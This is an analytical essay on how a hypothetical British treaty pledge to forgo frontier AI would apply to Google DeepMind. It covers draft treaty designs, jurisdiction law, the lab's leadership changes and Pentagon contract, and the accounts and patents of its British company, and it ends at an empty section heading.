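# Google DeepMind between Britain and the United States: which state's AI restraint would bind it

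## What a restraint agreement would ask of a lab with two home countries

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence division of Alphabet, Google's American parent company. It began as DeepMind, a London start-up that Google bought in 2014, and it still has researchers in London. It builds Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, which makes it a developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

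Some researchers and politicians want governments to limit or stop frontier AI development by treaty. Such a restraint agreement could treat every country alike, or it could divide countries into forgoing states, which promise not to develop frontier AI, and exempt states, which may continue, perhaps under conditions. Suppose Britain became a forgoing state and the United States an exempt one. Google DeepMind has a British company, staff in London and an American owner, Alphabet, which controls the computers the lab trains its models on. Britain's promise might stop the whole lab, stop only the London part, or do little more than move some jobs to California.

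The arrangement is hypothetical, and neither government has offered it. The nearest British proposal is *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, written by Des Browne, a former defence secretary, for RUSI, a London defence think tank. Browne argues that Britain should first prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then gather a coalition to prohibit it everywhere, with no exemption for the United States. Superintelligence means AI vastly more capable than humans in every domain, so banning it is a narrower commitment than giving up frontier AI. A bill before Parliament would ban superintelligence in Britain, but the government does not support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The prospect of American participation is no firmer, since Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent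 AI*, reported bills with the same aim in both countries.

There is at least an argument for a country of Britain's size to agree to forgo developing frontier AI. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to secure access to other countries' frontier AI and to build things that complement it, such as factories, robots and semiconductors. It does not recommend that they develop their own, because catching up with the United States looks very hard. A country with little chance of catching up gives up little by promising not to try. Whether that describes Britain depends on how far Google DeepMind counts as British.

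### What an agreement could forbid

Two published designs show the choices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary, released by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke offers no treaty text but assumes a limit like MIRI's and asks how the agreement should end.

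Both designs cap the training run, the computation that produces a model from data. The MIRI draft prohibits runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, requires advance reporting and inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the upper limit by mid-2025. Under this cap, a lab would need special permission to train its next frontier model.

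The draft uses operations as a proxy for danger because, although Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, nobody can confidently predict that before training it. Governments can find compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and a data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide. The draft would therefore require every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, to be in a declared and monitored facility, though the owner could keep the cluster.

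Under a cap on training runs, developers could still improve models through research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a run just under the cap would produce a model that would once have needed nine times as much computation. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of spreading a run across scattered sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Finke accepts that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models under the cap.

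The difference between limiting training runs and limiting research is large for Google DeepMind. A limit on training runs applies to whoever operates the data centre, while a British limit on research would apply to researchers in the London office even if every chip were in the United States.

An agreement could go further and forbid possession of the models. A training run produces a set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who holds them can run the model. Neither design bans holding them. The MIRI draft lets people keep using models that predate the treaty and limits only their further training, to 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues based that permission on the models of August 2025, which did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence merely by running. They add that once a model can cause catastrophe in use, or automate much of AI development, governments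 would have to control its use as well.

Possession of powerful models matters more when one country is exempt, because that country can keep producing new ones. If every country stopped, the stock would stay roughly as it was on the day the treaty took effect. If the United States were exempt, the British pledge would need a rule on whether people in Britain may hold an American model's weights, use the model over the internet, or do neither.

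### Whom the two designs bind

The MIRI limits apply to "each Party", and no state is exempt. But the United States and China are the only initial members of the draft's Executive Council, and either can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system. Inspectors from both countries must approve any run in the monitored band, in person, at the site, so a medium-sized training run in Britain would need American and Chinese consent.

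The closest the draft comes to an exemption is letting the technical body allow larger runs for activities such as developing medical technology or self-driving vehicles, again subject to an American or Chinese veto. Staying out of the treaty would not exempt a country either, because members would refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and the draft authorises sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against a state that pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues hold that a halt works only if it covers every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. On that reasoning, a treaty that bound Britain and exempted the United States would leave out the country whose restraint matters most.

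Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign. Britain and the United States both belong to NATO, so the cap would bind both, and again no signatory is exempt. Finke does consider letting a joint international AI project continue while all other developers stay under the cap, but no single country would hold that exemption.

The exit terms still matter because Britain and the United States could be split if one of them withdrew. Finke recommends a five-year term, with a possible two-year extension, and lets a state leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. If the American government used this clause, it could resume the restricted work with its data centres intact while Britain remained bound. Under the MIRI draft, leaving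 takes twelve months, and the departing state must first hand over its large chip clusters or make them inoperable.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) deliberately divides its members. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including Britain and the United States, which promise not to help others get nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them. The text does not forbid the states without weapons from helping the states that have them. An AI treaty on the same pattern would leave Britain free to lend its researchers to an American programme. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would bar members from assisting prohibited research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, supervising or teaching it. If the draft exempted the United States, it would need to specify whether American frontier research still counted as prohibited when someone in London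 helped with it.

A proposal can borrow from the NPT without copying its two classes of member. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would withhold large quantities of the best AI chips from states that had not met international safeguards, and any state could qualify by meeting them.

The "US National Project" in Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is the published scenario closest to an American exemption. In it, the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide, relying on its own strength rather than anyone's permission. Barnett and Scher, who favour a global halt, rate this course as high-risk for war, loss of control over AI and lasting authoritarian rule. If Britain gave up developing advanced AI in this scenario, it might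 have no treaty with Washington, only a promise of its own.

### From the treaty to the company

A treaty creates duties for the states that join it. Google DeepMind would not be a party to a restraint agreement, so the agreement would bind it only through some state's domestic law. Congress gave treaties domestic force in this way when it passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998 and when it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents. Their draft agreement requires each member to set up an agency with power to punish forbidden research, and to pass any statutes needed to do so.

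Under the MIRI draft, each member agrees not to conduct training runs above the limits and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. The second commitment is the one that covers private firms. How it would apply to a lab with two home countries depends almost entirely on what "jurisdiction" covers, which is not among the twenty terms the draft defines. Finke's paper has no wording that would bind companies. It refers throughout to signatory states and treats companies as interested parties that would work hard to satisfy the conditions for lifting the cap.

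In international law, jurisdiction covers two powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's right to make rules for a person or an act. Jurisdiction to enforce is its right to compel obedience, by searching premises, seizing property or making arrests, and it normally ends at the border. The Permanent Court of International Justice distinguished the two in the *Lotus* case of 1927, where it said that a state has wide freedom to make rules about events abroad but may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission.

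A state needs some connection to a company to make rules for it. Territory is the least controversial connection, because a country's law applies to whatever the company does there. Nationality is also well established. A company ordinarily has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, and that state may regulate it even when it acts abroad.

Control through ownership is more disputed. When a state claims authority over a foreign company because its nationals own it, the country of incorporation tends to object. The International Court of Justice gave ownership little weight in the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970. Belgium had brought a claim for the mostly Belgian shareholders of a company incorporated in Canada, and the court held that the right to protect the company belonged to Canada. The case concerned diplomatic claims, not regulation, so it does not settle what an owner's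 government may order a subsidiary to do.

In an invented example, Larch Ltd is an English company with an office in Leeds, wholly owned by Larch Inc., a Delaware company with a data centre in Ohio. Parliament bans large training runs by anyone in Britain and by British companies anywhere. If Larch Ltd trains a large model in Leeds, the ban applies because the training takes place on British territory. If Larch Ltd sends its engineers to Ohio to train the model there, the ban still applies because the company is British. But if Larch Inc. trains the model in Ohio with its own American employees, neither territory nor nationality gives Britain a basis for applying the ban. Britain also cannot reach Larch Inc. through ownership, because the British company is the subsidiary, not the parent.

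Parliament could still pass a law that governs acts outside Britain and names foreign parent companies. In October 2026, British ministers proposed a clause that would let them regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Under a law that named foreign parents, a British court could fine Larch Inc. and collect from whatever it owned in Britain, including its shares in Larch Ltd. But British inspectors could not enter the data centre in Ohio and switch off the machines unless the United States agreed.

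Washington is better placed because it can give orders to Larch Inc., an American company on American soil, and Larch Inc. chooses the directors of Larch Ltd. Washington can therefore influence what happens in Leeds without relying on the disputed claim that it may command an English company directly.

Treaty drafters can specify more precisely which of these connections a member must use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues take as a model for several of their articles, requires each member to forbid anyone on its territory to commit the banned acts. It also requires members to extend their criminal law to their nationals abroad, but only to individuals, not companies. If a British AI pledge copied that wording, Parliament could apply the ban to what a British company did at a data centre in Ohio, but would not have to.

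The MIRI commentary considers a case much like Google DeepMind's, in which a company in one jurisdiction employs someone in a second who remotely operates chips in a third. Scher and colleagues want each state to be responsible for the part in its own jurisdiction, which covers all the work if all three states are members. If the United States were exempt, the company and the chips could both fall outside the agreement, and the British pledge would then apply only to the employee.

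## Who has directed the lab since Google bought it

If Britain promised to forgo frontier AI, ministers would need to know who at Google DeepMind could carry out the promise. A chief executive in London with authority over Gemini could at least agree to stop, but a London office that takes instructions from California could only pass the request on. Google has had final authority over the lab since 2014, but the share of its AI work it leaves to London has grown and shrunk. In August 2026 it gave responsibility for Gemini to an executive in California.

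### The sale and its conditions

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million, its largest European purchase up to then, according to MDWiki's *Mustafa Suleyman*. The blog tianpan.co (2026), reviewing a new history of the company, gives the price as $650 million, nearly the same amount at the exchange rate of the time.

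Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, recounts the sale in his history *The Infinity Machine* (2026). A *Book review* on the forum LessWrong summarises his account. DeepMind had enough money at first, but funding grew tight, and by late 2012 its early backer Peter Thiel had decided not to invest more, partly because of the cost. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but disliked spending his time on fundraising. The reviewer thinks he resigned himself to giving up significant control because he would rather be a scientist than a commander.

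The founders tried to limit what Google could do with their work by seeking an ethics board to oversee the technology and a ban on military use.

Google agreed to the board, but both companies declined to name its members, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had any influence. In 2017 DeepMind opened a unit to study the ethical and social effects of AI, but it was a research group with no authority to overrule Google. By 2021, seven years after the sale, the plan was for an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives to review DeepMind's work (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*).

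The military condition lasted longer. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from the lab in June 2026 over a Pentagon contract, describes it in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) as an explicit promise that DeepMind's AI would never serve military or weapons purposes.

In 2018 Google and DeepMind each made the promise more public. After employees protested against Project Maven, a contract under which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, Google abandoned the project and published its AI Principles. These ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google also dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract that year. DeepMind and all its co-founders signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without a human decision.

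Google deleted the two prohibitions from its principles in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for AI leadership, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. By December 2025 the Pentagon had opened a platform running on Gemini to all its personnel, and in March 2026 Google supplied the Pentagon with AI agents for unclassified work.

Hassabis has told staff that the principles "haven't changed", because Google still asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner replies that a principle is a commitment a company makes in advance so that it cannot later talk itself out of it. Turner is right on this point. The 2018 text named things that Google would refuse to build, while the 2025 text lets Google decide each case as it arises. A customer or a government has much more to gain by pressing a company that has left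 itself free to say yes.

### The plan for a separate legal structure

DeepMind's managers wanted more than assurances. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years seeking an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research, and that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind told its staff in late April that the talks were over, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Singh writes that the options included a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use.

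The sole shareholder of an English company can dismiss its directors and rewrite its articles of association, the company's constitution. Any independence that the articles grant the lab therefore lasts only as long as its owner wants.

In a partial spin-out, Google would have kept some of the shares and other investors would have held the rest. English company law requires 75% of the votes to change a company's articles of association, so outsiders with more than a quarter of the votes could have stopped Google from removing a safeguard written into them. But dismissing a director takes only a simple majority, so Google could still have replaced the people in charge unless the outsiders held half the votes or the articles gave some directors special protection.

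The non-profit form would have limited Google's control further. English non-profits often register as companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. Nobody can sell such a company or take its profits as an owner could. Google could have funded the lab and bought its research under contract, but it could not have directed the lab as its owner. It would still have had a great deal of influence, because a lab that needs very large amounts of money and computing cannot easily defy the company that supplies both.

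Turner, drawing on a published account of the negotiations, writes that Hassabis wanted a semi-independent board so that Google's profit motive would not control a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, refused. The refusal is understandable, because Google had bought DeepMind and covered its costs for years, and it would have been handing over technology that it expected its own products to depend on.

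Hassabis then came to doubt that a board would have helped. In the remarks Turner quotes, he predicts that such a board would probably fail in a real crisis, and he relies instead on mutual trust and on taking part in decisions. OpenAI's experience offers some evidence for this view. Its non-profit board had full legal power over the company, but when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within days.

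Turner objects that an executive who takes part in decisions faces the same pressure as a board would, and has some extra reasons to give way. Executives own shares in the company and are friends with their colleagues, and nobody outside sees what they argued for. The order of events is also awkward, because Hassabis asked for a board first and settled on trust after Pichai turned him down.

For Britain, the legal structure matters more than whether a board would have been wise. If the spin-out had gone ahead, the London lab might now have outside shareholders or trustees whom a British government could negotiate with and whose consent Google would need to change the terms. After April 2021 the lab had only the freedom Google chose to give it.

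### More power for London, without independence

For a while, Google gave DeepMind a lot of independence. In April 2023, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, and *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind.

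The merger ended any prospect of DeepMind becoming separate, because it mixed DeepMind's people and projects with those of a group that had always belonged to Google, and the combined unit had a commercial purpose. But Pichai put Hassabis in charge of it. A chief executive in London now ran Alphabet's main AI work, including the development of Gemini, and the reporting line for researchers in California ran through Britain.

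Hassabis's authority grew further in 2024, after Google's image generator embarrassed the company. He demanded more control and got it, consolidating power in London, 5,000 miles from headquarters, according to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*. A British government would have had its best chance then of finding someone in London who could halt work on Gemini. Even then, Hassabis's authority came from an appointment that Pichai could change.

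He began to do so in June 2025. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, became Google's chief AI architect and a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai, and agreed to move from London to California. He also kept his old job, in which he reported to Hassabis, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). For the next fourteen months, the lab's most senior engineer reported to both Hassabis and Hassabis's boss, Pichai.

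According to The Next Web, oversight of Gemini moved to California with Kavukcuoglu. The same article cites a report by the news site Semafor that Hassabis had been withdrawing from daily management for a year and handing over Gemini and consumer AI.

### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google made the new arrangement official. Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He continues to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He is responsible for Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams.

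The company explained the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains notes to staff from Pichai and Hassabis. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that the decision was his own and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". He said he would advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders from the lab's new London offices. The notes describe an advisory role for Hassabis as chair of the division, with no power over the person who now runs it. The chair of a company's board, by contrast, can usually help remove its chief executive.

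Three engineers, speaking anonymously, told Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They also thought that a lab without its own chief executive would become more like an ordinary part of Google, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Some employees made the same point to Axios in *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, noting that Kavukcuoglu had received a lesser title than the one Hassabis gave up.

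A Google spokesperson disputed this, telling Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. The spokesperson also said, in the article's paraphrase, that the lab would keep "separate leadership and research autonomy" under Kavukcuoglu.

Reporters also looked for a motive. Google's flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, and several senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) described the change alongside Google co-founder Sergey Brin's efforts to motivate the staff. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that people close to the lab suspected a falling-out in which Kavukcuoglu had outmanoeuvred Hassabis, which The Next Web calls informed speculation. But one engineer told Nolan that they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. That fits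 Google's account that Hassabis had already stopped running Gemini, though the company says he was often in the London office and regularly visited California.

Outsiders cannot settle the question of motive, but it hardly matters for a British pledge. The chain of command does matter, and Google's own notes establish it. Until 2025, an instruction from Pichai about Gemini passed through a chief executive in London, who could argue, delay or threaten to resign. Since August 2026, such instructions have gone from Pichai to Kavukcuoglu, both of whom work in California. Hassabis may persuade them, but they do not need his agreement.

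Google also moved some of the people who check the lab's work. In late August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave Google DeepMind in early September and join Google's global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some staff worried that the team would lose its independence and become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* raised another concern, about the team's access.

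These fears may not come true, and a team outside the lab could in principle be freer to criticise it. But the team moved to a department that represents Google's interests to governments, not to an independent body. If a British regulator asked how dangerous a new model was, the people best able to answer might now work alongside those trying to influence the regulator.

### Could anyone in the lab stop the Pentagon contract?

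People without formal authority can sometimes block a decision by protesting or threatening to leave. Google's negotiations with the Pentagon in early 2026 tested this, because many staff objected and some of the lab's leaders had publicly pledged not to support one of the uses at issue.

In January the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". When Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged this in court.

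In April, Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. According to a post by Turner quoted in Fortune (2026), Google affirmed that it could not veto particular uses and agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. The contract includes language on what the Pentagon "should not" do with Gemini, but Turner says this language is not binding and considers the contract's terms weaker than OpenAI's.

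Turner had spent two months trying to prevent this. He thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but might care a great deal if Jeff Dean did. Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-lead of Gemini, had signed the 2018 weapons pledge. About 250 employees signed a petition asking him to oppose the deal. In March, Dean joined other AI researchers in signing a court brief supporting Anthropic.

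The New York Times reported that the brief added to Pentagon officials' worries that Google might back out of military work again, as it had in 2018. Staff could therefore make Google look unreliable, and this may have slowed the negotiations, but they could not end them.

Turner also wrote a 25-page alternative to the contract. It would have forbidden autonomous targeting without human control and created a seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud division. The body could have delayed a contract by no more than ten days. Pichai could still have overruled it, but a yearly report to all AI employees would have disclosed any such decision. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it. They passed Turner to their subordinates and, as he recounts in Transformer, never gave him an answer.

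In the days before the deal became public, about 600 employees, including senior researchers at the lab, signed an open letter to Pichai opposing classified work. Turner learned from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. that Google had signed the contract. He says the company never announced it internally.

The staff clearly failed to stop the deal, but it is not obvious that the lab's leaders tried. In January, Hassabis told a staff meeting that Google was "leaning more" into defence and national security work and that he was "very comfortable" with its approach, according to Claw Times, which relays a Business Insider report based on a recording. Turner knew of one senior person who worked hard to stop the deal, but apart from Dean, he saw no visible action from any of the leaders he had approached. Hassabis, the chief executive in London, had by then accepted the parent company's position, so Pichai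 did not have to overrule him, and it is unknown what would have happened if Hassabis had fought it.

Turner ran his campaign from San Francisco, not London, and concentrated on Dean, who was in California. Afterwards, in May, a group of London staff began a campaign for union recognition, which Nolan calls the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides have since disagreed about which staff the union would represent.

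British law can force an employer to recognise a union that has enough support, but the employer then normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. A recognised union could embarrass Google over its customers, and union members could strike over their own working conditions. But the union would have no right to a say in which contracts Google signs or which models it trains.

Employee pressure has worked before. The 2018 protests led Google to give up Project Maven, and Turner reports that in 2026 an internal ethics review apparently led Google to stop bidding for a drone contract. The difference may be that refusing had become riskier. The government did not threaten Google over Maven in 2018, but by April 2026 Google had watched the Pentagon try to punish Anthropic for refusing, while OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms.

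Those other companies also show that independence does not guarantee that a lab will refuse. Anthropic could refuse because no parent company could sign on its behalf. OpenAI had no parent either, and it agreed to the Pentagon's terms. If DeepMind had won its separate structure in 2021, it could have turned the contract down, but its leaders might well have signed anyway.

Dean left Google on 5 August, the day Hassabis changed jobs, to start a company with several colleagues. Google said the two moves were unconnected. Turner credits Dean with honouring the 2018 pledge, but acknowledges that no public evidence links the departure to the Pentagon contract.

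### What a promise from the parent is worth

A promise that its maker can withdraw still has some value. Google kept its ban on weapons work for more than six years and gave up real business because of it, and Hassabis ran Gemini from London. Both arrangements lasted while they suited the company, or at least did it little harm, and Google ended them when it felt it was falling behind. No court or regulator had a say, because Google had broken no law and no outsider had a right to object.

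The founders' position in 2014 explains much of this. Google made its promises to them, and after the sale they worked for Google. They could complain or resign, but they had sold the shares that would have let them vote against a change. The spokesperson's assurance of research autonomy in August 2026 is a similar promise. Kavukcuoglu may have a great deal of freedom, but Pichai can reduce it with another note to staff.

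A promise to stop developing frontier AI would strain such an arrangement far more than a ban on weapons did, because weapons work was a small part of Google's business. Frontier models now support its search engine, its cloud division and an app with more than 950 million monthly users, and the company expects to spend up to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, The Next Web reports. Alphabet would be giving up the technology it is spending that money on, while its American competitors kept developing it under the exemption.

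A British government could not safely base its pledge on a promise from the lab's leaders in London, however sincere. Hassabis no longer runs Gemini, and when he did, Pichai could overrule him. Britain would need a commitment from Alphabet itself that someone outside the company could enforce.

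## What the British company holds, and where the chips and researchers are

A British government that wanted an enforceable commitment would probably start with DeepMind Technologies Limited, the original start-up, which dates from September 2010. It is an English company, so Parliament can make rules for it and a British court can give it orders.

Google DeepMind, the lab, is a group of people and projects under one manager within Alphabet. This division has no legal existence of its own, so Alphabet's companies employ its researchers and own its chips and patents. The British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is one of those companies, but it employs none of the researchers and owns no computers of any value.

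### The company's accounts

DeepMind Technologies Limited's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 give a turnover of £1,325 million, all of it paid by other Alphabet companies for research and development. The directors approved these accounts in July 2025, a year before the reorganisation that moved control of the lab to California. The 2025 accounts were due at Companies House, the official register, on 30 September 2026.

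| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | £1,527m | £1,325m |
| Administration expenses | £1,391m | £1,114m |
| Staff and related costs within those expenses | £826m | £1,012m |
| All other administration expenses | £564m | £102m |
| Profit after tax | £113m | £174m |
| Tangible assets | £284,000 | £176,000 |
| Energy used | 6.7m kWh | 7.4m kWh |

The staff costs are payments to other companies in the group. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement on Alphabet's website, the company's workforce is "directly employed by other Alphabet group companies". Those companies bill DeepMind Technologies Limited for the researchers' time, and it adds a margin and charges the group for the research. The company lists among its business risks that the other companies may fail to attract and keep talented people.

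The British company has two directors, Valentine Bohan and Kenneth Yi. Neither Demis Hassabis nor Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, is a director. The directors leave daily decisions to management, which reports to the Alphabet board and gives the directors the same information. The company's accounts record that the 2023 merger with Google Brain, the biggest change in the lab's history, "had no impact on the operations of the company", so a regulator who watched only the company would have missed it.

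DeepMind Technologies Limited's tangible assets are worth £176,000, all of it in furniture and fixtures. The company once spent £709,000 on computer equipment but has since written the equipment's value down to zero. Its tangible assets are worth less than half the price of sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would not require owners to declare.

Most of its other assets are money owed to it. At the end of 2024, other Alphabet companies owed it £459 million, and it expected £212 million in tax refunds. It puts its spare cash into a pool that the whole group shares. The directors could treat the company as financially secure because Google LLC had promised in writing to support it for at least another twelve months.

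In the table, "other expenses" fall from £564 million in 2023 to £102 million in 2024. DeepMind attributes the drop in its total expenses to lower charges from other group companies, but does not itemise them. Some of the 2023 charges may have been for computing, in which case the British company had largely stopped paying for it by 2024. In any case, £102 million would not buy much frontier training. Alphabet's capital spending that year, mostly on servers and data centres, was more than $50 billion.

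Turnover has also risen and fallen with what the group pays the company for. It was £1,365 million in 2021 and £1,081 million in 2022, according to DeepMind's accounts. A British minister could not infer from a fall in turnover that the lab was doing less frontier research.

### The owners above it

DeepMind Technologies Limited has issued a single share, which has a face value of one hundredth of a penny and carries one vote. Another English company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, owns the share. Companies House's *Persons with significant control* lists Alphabet as the controlling owner until November 2019 and DeepMind Holdings since then, with the right to appoint and remove directors.

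Control of this second English company also lies outside London. In February 2025, Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED* listed two directors: Yi again, an attorney whose address was Google's New York office, and a regional financial controller in Dublin.

The next known owner is Google LLC. The British accounts describe it as an "intermediate parent" but do not state whether any other companies stand between it and DeepMind Holdings Limited. Google (2026) named the last two parent companies, XXVI Holdings Inc. and then Alphabet, in a filing at the US Supreme Court in August 2026. Alphabet's shares trade publicly, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes through a special class of shares.

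The chain of ownership runs from DeepMind Technologies Limited up through DeepMind Holdings Limited, Google LLC and XXVI Holdings Inc. to Alphabet. Britain has jurisdiction by nationality over the two DeepMind companies, which are English. It could forbid both to work on frontier AI anywhere in the world, and they would have to obey.

Alphabet could comply with a British order that named only DeepMind Technologies Limited without stopping any research. Other companies already employ the researchers and run the computers, so Alphabet could end its research contract with that company and buy the researchers' time from their employers. A British ban would therefore have to cover the work done in London, regardless of who employs the researchers.

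### Who owns the results

DeepMind Technologies Limited describes its business as contract research. In an ordinary research contract, the client pays the contractor whether or not the work succeeds, and receives any results. Multinational groups often use such contracts between their own companies, partly for tax reasons. The subsidiary earns a modest, predictable profit in the country where the researchers work, and the company that financed the research receives any later income from the invention.

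The accounts fit this pattern. The company adds a margin to its fees, and its turnover exceeded its administration expenses by about 10% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. But the accounts do not state who owns the research.

Under English law's default rules, an invention that an employee makes in the course of normal duties belongs to the employer, and so does the copyright in an employee's code. A client who commissions research gets only the rights that the contract provides. Other Alphabet companies employ the researchers, so one of those companies would own the work by default, and DeepMind Technologies Limited would own none of it unless an agreement gave it the rights. Groups like Alphabet rarely rely on the default rules, so ownership depends on their internal contracts.

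The balance sheet doesn't show whether the British company owns valuable patents either. The only intangible asset it lists is £1.2 million of goodwill from an acquisition. But accounting rules require companies to record research as an expense immediately, so the company could own hundreds of them without listing any.

### The patents and GDM Holding LLC

Patent records link the company to a great deal of research. IPqwery's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, a commercial database page, listed 424 entries under the company's name in June 2026, up from 411 in April. All but eight were international applications, single filings that let the applicant later seek patents in more than 150 countries. Each country then decides for itself whether to grant one. An international application is not itself a patent, although the database labels most of these "in force".

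The international applications from 2025 on the list's first pages name a second owner, an American company called GDM Holding LLC. One, filed that December, covers a way to divide a model's training among many processors. Another covers training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", a common way to make a model that needs less computing power than the original. Several applications from the second half of 2024 name only the British company.

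GDM Holding LLC could be named as the second owner for procedural reasons. The applications with two owners all have numbers beginning with "US", which means they went through the American patent office. That office accepts an international application only if at least one applicant is an American national or resident, so adding GDM Holding LLC would have let the lab file there. The international applications that name only the British company went through the European Patent Office, which accepts British applicants.

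GDM Holding LLC also seems to own substantial American patent rights. It received 34 American patents in the year to May 2026, according to IP Author's *Prosecution Insights* (2026), which draws on patent office data. Its pending applications go back to June 2021. Google adopted the name Google DeepMind only in April 2023, so if "GDM" stands for that, the company probably acquired the older applications from another company in the group. DeepMind Technologies Limited's own list had only four American entries, all pending, which is very few for a company with more than 400 international applications.

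International patent applicants may name different owners for different countries, so GDM Holding LLC probably takes the American rights and DeepMind Technologies Limited takes the rest. The American patent office's transfer records could confirm this. An American company, Google LLC, also owns the US trademark on the lab's name, as GleanMark's *DEEPMIND Trademark* shows.

The division matters because a patent applies only in the country that grants it. If a British government took control of DeepMind Technologies Limited and tried to use its patents to stop Gemini, it could sue over the use of an invention in Britain. But if GDM Holding LLC owned the American patent, Google could go on using the same invention in Ohio. Britain can also review some transfers of sensitive technology to foreign owners, but blocking a patent transfer would not stop a training run.

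The patents are more useful as a guide to what research a British pledge might cover. DeepMind Technologies Limited is the only named owner of a Canadian patent application for training a network in separate components, using many machines at once. The lab's researchers published this idea in 2024 under the name DiPaCo, as a way to train large models on machines with poor connections between them. The MIRI draft's limits on research would cover this kind of work, so a pledge that copied them would apply to research the British company does.

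### Where Gemini trains

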